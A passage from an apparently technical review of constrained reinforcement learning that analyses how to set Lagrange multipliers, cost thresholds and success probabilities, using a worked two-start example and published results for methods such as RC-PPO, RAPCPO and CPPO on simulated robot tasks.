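The last row holds because every state gives the same reward and the three shares of time always add up to 1. None of the behaviours in the other rows meets the requirements. At multipliers of 1, the duality gap is zero, as the theorem of Paternain and colleagues implies, and the weighted sum correctly gives 1/3 as the best share of time at the base. But finding a suitable policy among those that tie is as hard as solving the constrained problem.

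This difficulty affects problems that allow a fixed rate of failure or divide an agent's time. It needn't affect the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem with deterministic dynamics, because that problem can be solved without randomising.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state instead of looking for one final multiplier. The agent then chooses its action from its position and the current values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. During training, the program draws positions and multipliers at random and trains one policy to maximise the corresponding weighted sums. Maximising each weighted sum is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

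The multipliers start to move only when the agent is at work. After each short stretch of steps, the program updates the multiplier for region i by

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i-\eta\,(f_i-\tfrac13)\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the stretch that the agent spent in that region. With η = 0.5, a stretch without a visit raises the multiplier by 0.17, and a stretch spent entirely in the region lowers it by 0.33. The multiplier thus works as a memory of how far the agent is behind. Once it is high enough, the agent goes to that region and stays until it has caught up.

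They prove that, if strict feasibility holds and the rewards are bounded, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. The basic version of the proof also assumes that each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run reward. The average objective falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to η. No single policy has to solve the problem. In their simulation, the agent switched between never staying in the first region and always staying there, and its share of time there still averaged a third.

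An ordinary Lagrangian method switches in the same way, but it has to retrain the policy whenever the best behaviour changes. In a test of this method, the first region's multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy changed about 8,000 rollouts later. The policy that took the multiplier as an input switched in the same rollout. The two tests used very different step sizes, so the delays aren't directly comparable, but the ordinary method still has to relearn.

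In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. The test was fairly lenient, since the requirements left half of the agent's time free and there was no other objective to maximise.

The guarantee suits a patrol robot, because the robot's requirement is about shares of time over a long period. It is less useful for separate drone flights, because the multipliers would have to carry over from one flight to the next, and a single flight could still exceed the limit by a wide margin.

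Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, put the accumulated violation z itself in the state. Each step then earns

$$\tilde r=r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where z′ is the violation after the step and Φ is a function that is flat below zero, then curves upwards, and finally rises in a straight line. Its slope acts as the multiplier: further violations cost nothing while the agent is ahead of its requirement, and cost more as it falls behind, up to a fixed maximum. The reward function on the enlarged state never changes, which avoids a complication that moving multipliers cause in proofs.

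For finite problems, Yu and colleagues prove that after T steps both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as √T, so the average violation per step shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The proof assumes that the designer knows the rewards, the costs and the margin by which some policy meets the cost thresholds. Their result suggests that a fixed reward falls short partly because the state leaves out the violation so far. Once the state includes it, one fixed reward can guide the agent close to the constrained optimum.

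### Getting a single policy out of training

Some designers need a policy they can deploy without updating multipliers, but earlier guarantees offer them little help. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), methods from 2002 and 2012 had guarantees only in the limit of infinite training, and an influential method from 2020 had guarantees only for the average of the policies produced during training.

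Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, describe two practical problems with that average. The designer has to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each deployment. The constraint then holds only on average across these random picks, and any single policy may violate it badly. In a small finite problem, the designer can use the stored policies' visit frequencies to combine them into one policy, but this is hard with neural networks.

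The usual way to break the tie is to add a small reward for randomness. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the agent's action is, and the program adds τ times the entropy to the weighted sum. Each multiplier then has exactly one best policy. In the monitoring problem with both multipliers at 1, all policies earn the same reward, so the best policy is the one with the highest entropy. That policy is to toss a fair coin in every state, which happens to be what the designer wants.

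If the requirements are less symmetric, a small change in the multiplier produces the right mixture. Consider again the drone that flies straight with probability q and otherwise drifts, where flying straight adds 3 to the reward and 6 to the cost. With an entropy bonus on this choice, the best probability is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3-6\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

At τ = 0.1, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.518 lowers q from 0.5 to 0.25 and the average cost from 7 to 5.5. Without entropy, any multiplier above 0.5 would make the drone drift every time.

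The entropy term also adds unwanted randomness. In the two-start example with K = 31 and w = 1, going left from B is worth only 1 more than the dead end. At τ = 1, the agent goes left 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.1, more than 99.99% of the time. A designer who needs the agent to arrive therefore has to keep τ small compared with the margin the bonus provides.

Lu and colleagues use entropy to prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best reward and violates no limit by more than ε. When their method updates the policy once for each change of the multiplier, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates, ignoring logarithms, so halving ε takes about 11 times as much work. Solving the inner problem accurately before each change of the multiplier lowers the exponent to 2, counting the inner updates, and halving ε then takes about 4 times as much work. An earlier result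 with similarly weak assumptions about starting states applied only to runs of fixed length and had an exponent of 10, so halving ε took about 1,000 times as much work.

These figures are upper bounds for finite problems, and for large ones under further conditions on how well simple policies can represent the values. Their paper opens with a demonstration involving a choice between two actions, in which the 2020 method oscillates and theirs settles. We can't yet conclude much about deep networks from either result.

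### Tasks that no reward expresses

The cases so far begin with one intended policy. The two-state example from Abel and colleagues showed that if a designer would accept any policy from a list, there may be no *Markov* reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. A Markov reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. Abel and colleagues also prove that for some rankings of policies and some rankings of runs, no Markov reward reproduces the ranking.

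In a simple case, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do, so four policies are acceptable. If all four were optimal, each direction would be an optimal move in every square, so a policy that kept changing direction would be optimal too.

For some tasks, no reward works with any discount factor. A weaker requirement lets acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. The two-state example can meet this requirement. Its only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both states, so a lower reward for that action ranks the three acceptable policies above it. But the agent will then never take the second action, because the policy that avoids it in both states has the highest value.

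Inexpressible tasks seem to be fairly common when the list of acceptable policies is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random lists for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random lists may not resemble the tasks people care about, though. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly conclude that a single Markov reward can't express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks.

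Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test. Their algorithm calculates how often each state is visited under each acceptable policy and under every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and every neighbouring policy a lower one. These conditions are linear, so a standard solver either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But the designer has to supply the acceptable policies and a full model of the environment, so the test is of little use to someone training an agent to find a good policy.

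Uncertainty about the environment makes the problem harder. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The discounting example shows a simpler version of this for uniform bonuses, if one treats its two starts as separate environments. A bonus of 25 works for the first and 40 for the second, but no uniform bonus works for both, so a designer who doesn't know which one the agent will face can't choose a bonus that is sure to work.

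## Whether a cost threshold can be chosen in advance

A designer who uses a CMDP chooses a threshold X instead of a weight. X is in the same units as cost, such as battery charge, so its meaning is clear before training. But So and colleagues object that knowing what X means isn't enough to choose its value. If X is too small, no policy can meet it and training becomes unstable. If it is too large, the agent ignores cost. The two-start example shows that a threshold between these extremes can also be wrong.

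### Every threshold in the two-start example

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ again be the probabilities of going left from A and from B. With So and colleagues' rewards, the CMDP is

$$\max\ 10-5p_A+10p_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad 10-5p_A+15p_B\le X.$$

The lowest possible expected cost is 5, which the agent gets by going left from A and into the dead end from B, so no policy can meet a threshold X below 5. The highest possible reward is 20, which the agent gets by going right at A and left at B. That policy has a cost of 25, so setting X to 25 or more does not change which policy is best.

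For thresholds between 5 and 25, the agent uses its cost allowance where it gains the most reward per unit of cost. Starting from the lowest-cost policy, switching completely from left to right at A adds 5 to the reward and 5 to the cost, or one unit of reward per unit of cost. Switching completely from the dead end to the goal at B adds 10 to the reward and 15 to the cost, or two-thirds of a unit of reward per unit of cost. The agent therefore completes the switch at A before it starts the one at B.

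| Threshold X | Left from A | Left from B | Expected reward | Runs that reach a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | never | 5 | 50% |
| 7.5 | half the time | never | 7.5 | 50% |
| 10 | never | never | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | never | two times in three | 16.67 | 83% |
| 25 or more | never | always | 20 | 100% |

No threshold produces the intended policy. Even X = 20, the intended policy's exact cost, gives the policy described in the previous section, which earns more reward but fails in one run out of six. Raising X to 25 makes the agent arrive every time, but it then takes the high-cost goal in every run from A.

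Any X from 20 to just under 25 would work if the agent could use only deterministic policies, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO train randomised ones.

### One right threshold with a uniform bonus

The rewards cause much of this trouble, as they did for the weighted sum. Suppose every goal pays the same bonus K. The expected reward is then $0.5K(1+p_B)$, which doesn't depend on $p_A$. To reach the goal from B as often as possible within the threshold, the agent has to save cost at A, so it goes left there. For X between 5 and 20, the solution is $p_A=1$ and

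$$p_B=\frac{X-5}{15}.$$

At X = 20, both probabilities are 1 and the intended policy is the only solution.

A threshold X below 20 makes the agent abandon goals. Each unit below 20 lowers the share of successful runs by 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. At X = 17, 10% of runs fail, and the policy is the same one that minimises cost when the designer requires success in 90% of runs.

When the threshold X is above 20, the agent can reach a goal in every run without using its full cost allowance, and it gets no extra reward for leaving the rest unused. At X = 22, it can take the high-cost goal in up to 40% of the runs from A without losing any reward. At X = 25, it can do so in all of them.

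An overestimate of X therefore wastes at most the excess, while an underestimate causes failures, so overestimating is safer when X is uncertain. Overestimating a goal bonus is safer still because, without discounting, any bonus above the required minimum gives the same policy. Adding a small weight on cost to the CMDP would remove the waste. With a uniform bonus, however, any positive weight below K/30 recovers the intended policy without a threshold.

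The right threshold is 20, the lowest expected cost at which the agent always arrives, which is the optimal value of the original problem. To set X exactly, the designer has to know that value, though not the policy that attains it. Ruling out infeasible and vacuous thresholds is necessary, but it leaves the range from 5 to 25.

### Starts and discounting

The right threshold also changes with the mix of starting states, even if no route becomes cheaper or dearer. Suppose that 80% of runs begin at B. Always arriving then costs at least 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 30 = 26. With X still at 20 and a uniform bonus, the agent goes left from B only three times in four, and a fifth of all runs fail. If 80% of runs begin at A instead, the lowest cost of always arriving is 14. A threshold of 20 then lets the agent take the high-cost goal in up to three-quarters of the runs from A. The bonus has to exceed 30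 times the weight in all three cases. (RC-PPO avoids the problem because it finds a separate threshold for every start.)

Discounting makes X harder to interpret as a physical quantity. Two flights may each drain 100 units of battery, one at 1 unit per step for 100 steps and the other at 5 units per step for 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, their discounted costs are about 63 and 91. A designer who knows the battery's capacity can't convert it into a threshold on discounted cost without knowing how long the flight will take.

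### How researchers set thresholds

Benchmark tasks have no customer who can name an acceptable limit. Experiments in Safety Gym usually apply a fixed threshold of 25. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses a later suite, Safety Gymnasium, and sets a different threshold for each task. In the suite's navigation tasks, a run lasts 1,000 steps and each collision costs 1. The paper allows an average cost of 20 when a robot has to reach a target, 35 when it has to push a box there, and 40 when it has to press the correct button among moving obstacles.

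They say it is standard practice to set higher thresholds for harder tasks. They think researchers learn little from a uniform threshold, because a loose one does not constrain the policy in easy tasks and a tight one cannot be met in hard tasks. They ran an experiment to confirm this.

"Infeasible" seems too strong for the hard tasks, given the reported results. RLSF, one of the methods compared, learned an overly strict limit and had an average cost of only 4.3 in the button task, so thresholds well below 20 are attainable there. But its return was −2.0, while an agent trained with the true costs and a threshold of 40 had a return of 9.0. In the pushing task, RLSF had a cost of 20.1 and a return of 1.1, while the agent with the true costs had a return of 4.8. Some policies can meet tight thresholds in these tasks, but perhaps none of them performs the tasks well.

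Thresholds that rise with difficulty are reasonable for comparing algorithms because they keep the constraint active in every task. They are harder to defend as safety requirements, since a robot's owner wouldn't accept twice as many collisions for a harder job. Such thresholds reflect what agents can achieve, which researchers learn by training them. The thresholds that So and colleagues set for competing methods likewise came from their own algorithm's average cost.

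Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, work out the range of usable thresholds. They study a *contextual bandit*, a simpler problem in which the learner makes one choice per round after seeing the current conditions. In one task, a simulated drone must rise to 1 metre, and the learner picks one of six controllers after seeing the drone's starting state and load. Fast controllers track the target better but overshoot it, and the cost is the height of the overshoot.

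Picking the controller with the least expected overshoot in each situation gives an average overshoot of about 0.44 cm. Ignoring overshoot and picking the best tracker gives about 2.0 cm. Any threshold between these two values is feasible and has some effect, and Pandit and colleagues use 1.75 cm. In their other task, the learner chooses thermostat schedules for a building, trading energy use against discomfort. The usable range there is about 0.01 to 34.9 degree-hours of discomfort per day, and they use 10.

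With a few controllers and a known list of starting conditions, the designer can find the two ends of the threshold range with little more than averaging. In a reinforcement-learning task, this would take two training runs, one that minimises cost alone and one that ignores cost. In the two-start example, those runs would give costs of 5 and 25, and the designer would still have to find the right threshold, 20, between them.

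### Close to the lowest feasible cost

A feasible threshold can still be expensive to train with if it is close to the lowest attainable cost. Let ζ be the *slack*, the difference between X and that lowest cost, and let $\pi_s$ be a policy that attains it. If there is no duality gap, the best constrained reward R* equals the maximum of the Lagrangian at the right multiplier λ*. The policy $\pi_s$ can't exceed that maximum, so

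$$R^*\ \ge\ R(\pi_s)+\lambda^*\zeta,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{R^*-R(\pi_s)}{\zeta}.$$

If a designer knows only that expected rewards lie between 0 and 20, the bound becomes 20/ζ, which grows without limit as the slack ζ shrinks, even though the multiplier itself may stay small. In the two-start example with the original rewards, λ* never has to exceed 1, but the bound is 200 at X = 5.1.

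Pandit and colleagues' drone shows a similar gap. When they tightened the threshold from 2.0 to 0.5 cm, the required multiplier rose from 0.11 to 6.04, but their algorithm's cap on the multiplier, set at twice the theoretical bound, was about 700 at 0.5 cm. Learning also slowed. With thresholds of 1 cm or more, the average overshoot settled at the threshold within a few thousand rounds. At 0.5 cm, it had come only within 0.05 cm of the threshold after 20,000 rounds, a distance almost as large as the 0.06 cm slack.

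Worst-case results on the amount of experience that learning requires depend on how strictly the final policy must respect the threshold. For runs of H steps with S states and A actions, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a requirement proportional to

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

when the policy may lose up to ε of reward and exceed the threshold by up to ε. That is no more than learning without any constraint requires. If the policy may not exceed the threshold at all, the requirement becomes

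$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the stricter requirement multiplies the experience needed by $(H/\zeta)^2$. For runs of 100 steps, the factor is 100 at a slack of 10 and 10,000 at a slack of 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already shown the same dependence on ζ for discounted problems and proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence in the worst case.

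The dependence exists because an algorithm that learns from samples must aim for a slightly tighter threshold to be sure of meeting the real one. Tightening by Δ can lose up to about λ*Δ of reward. Since λ* can be as large as about 1/ζ, keeping the loss below ε requires a Δ of about εζ, and estimating costs that precisely takes on the order of 1/(εζ)² samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses this approach for average reward per step, with a tightening of εζ/32 and a cap of 8/ζ on the multiplier. The designer has to know ζ as well as X to set either number.

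If X is infeasible, a basic Lagrange multiplier never converges. In the two-start example with X = 4, the original rewards and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 per update even after the agent reaches the lowest possible cost of 5, and it passes 100 within a thousand updates. A unit of cost then counts a hundred times as much as a unit of reward, so the reward has almost no influence on training. Correcting the threshold to 20 then lowers λ by 1.5 per update while the agent stays at a cost of 5, so λ takes about 66 updates to drop below 1, where the agent's behaviour starts to change.

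Pandit and colleagues avoid this build-up by recalculating the weight from scratch in each round. They use the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost within the threshold, or the cap if no permitted weight does. Total violations were 6 to 9 times lower than with two methods that accumulate past violations. However, the cap has to be high enough. The building task required a weight of 0.31, and with a cap of 0.1 the average discomfort stayed near 29, almost three times the threshold. Caps of 5 and 10 brought it close to the threshold.

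In many reach-avoid tasks, an overly low threshold is still feasible, but it makes the agent reach the goal less often. The drone on the launch pad can stay there at no cost, so it can meet any X of zero or more. With X = 2, the best policy takes off in only half of all runs, so training can converge and the agent can satisfy its constraint while half of the deliveries never happen. The warning from So and colleagues about infeasibility applies when even failing has a cost, as it does for a drone that starts in the air and uses power to hover.

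### Choosing the threshold after training

One way to avoid an early choice is to train a single policy that accepts the threshold as an input. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, do this for agents that learn from recorded data, such as the tracks of ships in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be dangerous. They add a budget δ to the state and estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected discounted cost that can follow action a in state s. The agent may take only actions for which

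$$Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta,$$

and it chooses among them for reward. In a deterministic environment, a step that costs c changes the budget to (δ − c)/γ. The division by γ restates the remaining budget in the next step's terms, so at γ = 0.99 a budget of 10 becomes about 6.06 after a step that costs 4. In random environments, tracking the exact remainder doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the threshold, so they track a different quantity.

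The cost estimate depends on neither the reward nor the policy being trained, so the method doesn't need a multiplier. The same trained agent can also work with any starting budget. The designer still has to set that budget, but can try several values and look at the results before choosing one.

With a uniform bonus, trying several thresholds can reveal the right one. In the two-start example, a policy that takes a threshold X on average cost as its input would reach a goal in 83% of runs at X = 15, 97% at X = 19 and 100% from X = 20 upwards. The designer would pick the point where the success rate stops rising. This search is practical because a hundred test runs at X = 19 would almost always include a failure. With the original rewards, the success rate rises steadily from 50% at X = 10 to 100% at X = 25, so the designer could not identify 20 as the right threshold this way.

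Brahmanage and Kumar's deterministic version is less suited to this example because it applies the budget to each run. From B, any budget below 30 allows only the dead end. A budget of 30 lets the agent reach the goal from B, but it also lets the agent reach either goal from A. $Q_C^*$ also counts the cost of failing, so it is zero for the dead end, whereas RC-PPO's search finds the lowest cost of reaching a goal.

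### A price for exceeding the threshold

A *resilient* constraint lets the agent relax the threshold by an amount u if it pays a price h(u):

$$\max_{\pi,\,u\ge 0}\ R(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le X+u.$$

Suppose every goal in the two-start example gives a reward of K = 30 and the designer starts with X = 10. Each extra unit of cost then adds one unit of reward until the cost reaches 20, and nothing after that. If relaxing the threshold by u carries a penalty of αu, with α between 0 and 1, the agent relaxes it to 20. The designer only has to start below 20 and set a low enough penalty, without knowing that number in advance. If X starts above 20, the agent has no reason to tighten it.

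With this price, u is simply the excess of cost over X, so the problem is the same as maximising

$$R(\pi)-\alpha\,\max\big(0,\ C(\pi)-X\big).$$

This is a soft constraint that penalizes cost above X at a fixed rate α, which caps the multiplier. Starting from X = 5 or X = 0 would give the same policy. At X = 0 the penalty applies to all cost, so it is the ordinary weighted sum with w = α. The designer has therefore chosen a weight instead of a threshold.

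If the penalty rises more steeply the further the threshold is relaxed, as with h(u) = 0.1u², the agent stops relaxing at u = 5, where another unit of cost would add as much to the penalty as to the reward. The threshold becomes 15, and 83% of runs reach a goal. This suits a designer who has a real cost target and would accept small excesses more readily than large ones. Because the final threshold depends on both X and the shape of h, the method doesn't suit a designer who wants the agent to reach a goal every time at the lowest cost.

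Neither a weighted sum nor a cost threshold corrects badly ranked goals. Under So and colleagues' original rewards, the agent keeps earning more reward by incurring more cost, up to a cost of 25. With a constant penalty below 2/3 per unit of cost, the agent therefore goes past 20 to 25, where a threshold would no longer constrain it.

### Limits learned from labelled runs

People who can't state a limit may still recognise a run that exceeds it. Some researchers infer constraints from expert demonstrations, which Li and colleagues consider expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. In the two-start example, a demonstrator who always took the lowest-cost route to a goal would reveal the threshold of 20, but also the policy.

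Li and colleagues use simpler information. A labeller compares two runs and marks each one as safe or unsafe. From these labels, a network learns a cost function whose threshold is zero, so unsafe runs should have positive predicted costs. In the standard model, the probability that the labeller prefers run 1 to run 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C_1-\hat C_2}},$$

where $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$ are the predicted costs.

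This model can rank every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong, and a CMDP limits the average. Suppose the true threshold is 20, nine runs have a cost of 10 each, and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which exceeds the threshold. If the network predicts −1 for each safe run and +1 for the unsafe one, all its labels and comparisons are correct, but the predicted average is −0.8, so the policy appears to meet the constraint. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs often have this pattern because one collision tends to lead to others.

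Their remedy is a *dead zone*, which pushes the predicted costs of unsafe runs above a positive margin instead of just above zero. In the three navigation tasks, it brought the true average cost below the threshold:

| Task | Threshold | Trained on true costs | Standard model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
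| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

In two of the tasks, the return was close to that of the agent trained on true costs, but in the pushing task it was lower, at 3.2 compared with 4.8.

These results don't establish that people can supply a threshold this way. The labels came from a program that knew the true costs and threshold, and Li and colleagues assume that labels contain no mistakes. Each method used 20,000 label queries. The recorded runs came from an agent trained on the true costs. Someone also has to choose the margin. A margin of 1 worked best in the two tasks where they compared several values, while 2 made the agent overcautious. Labels alone can't fully determine the margin, because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how far a run exceeded the limit.

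The approach suits safety limits better than it suits minimising cost. People may agree on when a robot has hit too many things. For a drone's battery use, there may be no limit to infer, since the designer wants the lowest use that still gets the drone to its destination.

### A required success probability

Pan and colleagues ask the designer to choose a success probability p, which is also a threshold and can also be too low or too high. They varied p on Safety Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to get past an obstacle to reach a goal, with 10% random noise on its actions.

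| Required probability p | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot hardly moves. Cost is minimal and it rarely reaches the goal. |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | The robot usually reaches the goal at a moderate cost. |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Cost rises sharply, with only a small gain in the reach rate. |

At p = 0, every policy meets the requirement, so the lowest-cost behaviour is optimal. When p is close to 1, the noise may make the required reliability unattainable from many states. RAPCPO minimises cost only in states where it estimates that the current policy meets the requirement. If p exceeds the estimated reliability in almost every state, the algorithm trains mostly for reliability and does little to reduce cost. If the threshold X is too low, the agent instead reduces cost at the expense of reaching the goal.

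A designer can say more about p than about X before training, because p always lies between 0 and 1 and its meaning doesn't depend on the lengths of the routes or the mix of starts. A wide range of p values also worked, though Pan and colleagues tested only one task. However, the designer can't know in advance how much reliability the noise allows.

The range is also wide because the way RAPCPO resolves conflicts between cost and success tends to push reliability above the required level. If it solved the stated problem exactly, a robot with p = 0.1 could fail in up to 90% of runs whenever failing had a lower cost, but the robot still reached the goal at a high rate. With the default of p = 0.5, it succeeded in about 94% of runs in one comparison. Changing p within this range therefore seems to have little effect on how often the robot succeeds. This protects a designer who sets p too low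 by mistake, but a designer who would accept more failures in return for a lower cost may not get the saving.

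## What the robotics experiments show

The two-start example is small enough to solve by hand, but nobody knows the best policy for a hopping robot or a drone in wind, so experiments on such tasks can only compare trained policies. A trained policy can have a high cost because the designer set the wrong problem, or because training didn't find the best policy for that problem. We mostly can't determine which is the cause from the published comparisons.

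### Six tasks with and without shaping

So and colleagues compare RC-PPO, which searches for the smallest sufficient cost allowance, with existing methods on six simulated tasks:

- Pendulum: a weak motor swings a pendulum upright. There is no unsafe region.
- PointGoal: a small robot drives to a goal among hazards.
- Safety Hopper: a one-legged robot gets past an obstacle.
- Safety HalfCheetah: a two-legged robot lifts its feet over a barrier.
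- FixedWing: a simulated F-16 reaches a target strip.
- WindField: a drone crosses the windy city described in the first section.

The weighted-sum baselines are PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, trained with weights of 0.1 and 10. The CMDP baselines are RESPO and CPPO, the paper's name for the PID multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues. CPPO's thresholds are one tenth, one third and all of RC-PPO's average cost, which was measured first. For RESPO, the paper reports only the middle threshold, which worked best. Another baseline, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), learns to reach goals and ignores cost.

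When the only reward was the goal bonus, the competitors rarely reached the goal on any task, and RC-PPO had the highest reach rate on all of them. The comparison favored RC-PPO because it learns from the function g, which in these tasks grows with distance from the goal. This gave RC-PPO guidance at every step, while the competitors got none until they happened to reach the goal.

Reward shaping gave the competing methods similar guidance, and several then reached the goal about as often as RC-PPO, but at a higher cost. Those with the high weight or the lowest threshold still often failed. The large-bonus rule predicts the failures at the high weight. With a bonus of 20 and a weight of 10, reaching the goal is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2, and RC-PPO's cost on Pendulum was about 35.

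### Pendulum in detail

The published figures are most complete for Pendulum. So and colleagues report the cost, which they label "additional cumulative cost", only for methods that reached the goal in nearly every run. The last column shows results with strong random noise added to the trained policy's actions.

| Method | Reach rate | Cost | Cost with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 1.00 | 35.3 | 132.9 |
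| RESPO, middle threshold | 1.00 | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| SAC, weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 156.3 | 270.5 |
| CPPO, highest threshold | 1.00 | 212.7 | 298.4 |
| CPPO, middle threshold | 1.00 | 223.2 | 209.0 |
| CRL | 1.00 | 228.3 | 261.1 |
| CPPO, lowest threshold | 0.67 | – | – |
| PPO, weight 10 | 0.31 | – | – |
| SAC, weight 10 | 0.21 | – | – |

RC-PPO's policy swings the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which takes longer but incurs much less cost. Its cost on Pendulum was 64% below that of PPO with the low weight. Strong noise reduced this gap to 12%, which is unsurprising because RC-PPO's theory assumes deterministic dynamics. In WindField, where staying in the air uses power, RC-PPO's policy first moves downwind and arrives sooner.

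Other rows of the table show how much the results depend on training. PPO and SAC with a weight of 0.1 were trained to maximise the same weighted sum, yet SAC's policy had a 60% higher cost. RESPO and CPPO at the middle threshold differed even more, with costs of 92.0 and 223.2. This difference probably comes from how the two methods adjust their multipliers. The explanation given by So and colleagues is RESPO's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state, but Pendulum has no unsafe states, so that probability is zero and RESPO's objective reduces to CPPO's.

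CPPO also seems to have broken its own threshold. If a run lasts T steps and its discounted cost is at most X, its undiscounted cost is at most

$$\frac{X}{\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

Suppose that the highest threshold was about 35.3, RC-PPO's cost in the table. At γ = 0.99, a policy with an undiscounted cost of 212.7 could meet it only by taking about 180 steps and incurring nearly all of its cost at the end. CPPO is unlikely to have learned such a policy, because its reward favours early arrival. RC-PPO's policy met the same threshold and always arrived, so a good solution to CPPO's problem existed and training failed to find it.

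Other researchers have seen similar failures. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian baselines stayed above their cost limit for long periods of training. *Saute RL* reports that none of its Lagrangian methods converged on the Reacher task.

### The grid search

To test whether better coefficients would have let the competing methods match RC-PPO, So and colleagues trained PPO with a reward of R for reaching the goal, a penalty of P for each step outside it, and a weight w on cost. They tried five values of R from 2 to 20,000, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, and values of P from 1 to 10,000. (Their list of penalties contains 10,000 twice, so the grid has 60 distinct settings, or 75 if one of these should be 1,000.) RC-PPO outperformed the whole resulting frontier of reach rate against cost, which they take as evidence that its advantage comes from a better problem formulation.

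The grid is less varied than it looks. If a run ends on arrival at step T, the two goal terms add up to

$$\gamma^T R-P\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}=\gamma^T\Big(R+\frac{P}{1-\gamma}\Big)-\frac{P}{1-\gamma}.$$

If runs have no time limit, the last term is the same for every policy, including one that never arrives. At γ = 0.99, the penalty therefore has the same effect as adding 100P to the goal bonus, and the best policy depends only on the ratio (R + 100P)/w.

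The grid contains only eight distinct ratios between 10 and 300, and all the others are above 1,000. At a ratio of 1,000, arriving one step sooner offsets about 10 units of cost at the start of a run and 3.7 at step 100. On Pendulum, where RC-PPO's total cost for a run was about 35, most of these settings would reward an agent for hurrying. The search also left γ unchanged, so it couldn't correct errors caused by discounting.

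Very large coefficients can also disrupt training. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) warns of this for goal rewards. With P = 10,000, an agent that never arrives has a return of about −1,000,000, and the value network has to fit returns that large. The grid search's reward also has no shaping term.

The search is still useful evidence for an engineer choosing a method, because PPO did worse than RC-PPO at dozens of coefficient settings. But the frontier shows only the policies PPO learned, which may be much worse than the best policies the weighted sum allows.

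### Random outcomes and a second comparison

Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO, which lowers cost subject to a required success probability, on the same tasks except WindField. They added 10% Gaussian noise to the actions in Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah. Pendulum, PointGoal and FixedWing were deterministic. They set the required probability to 0.5 and gave the constrained baselines a threshold equal to RAPCPO's average minimum cost. They tried only one fixed weight, 0.1.

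With the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO reached the goal more often than RC-PPO:

| Task | RAPCPO | RC-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 78.49% | 62.29% |
| FixedWing | 88.67% | 73.98% |

Both tasks are deterministic, so they meet RC-PPO's assumptions. On Pendulum, the two methods had similar reach rates and costs. For their main comparisons on the other tasks, Pan and colleagues also trained RC-PPO for twice as long.

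They report the average cost of successful runs, failed runs and all runs. The overall average lies between the other two, and how close it is to each gives the approximate share of successful runs. The next table shows the average cost of a successful run, with this approximate success rate in brackets.

| Method | PointGoal | FixedWing | Safety Hopper | Safety HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
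| RAPCPO | 58.2 (79%) | 35.5 (89%) | 42.1 (91%) | 40.3 (78%) |
| RC-PPO | 100.8 (76%) | 54.1 (87%) | 63.8 (92%) | 66.4 (77%) |
| RESPO | 124.5 (80%) | 75.8 (92%) | 72.3 (95%) | 78.3 (84%) |
| PPO, weight 0.1 | 224.4 (72%) | 192.2 (82%) | 102.3 (85%) | 111.3 (75%) |
| CPPO (CVaR) | 82.8 (45%) | 43.3 (45%) | 59.0 (52%) | 46.9 (37%) |
| Saute | 61.0 (39%) | 36.2 (36%) | 47.5 (43%) | 42.0 (35%) |

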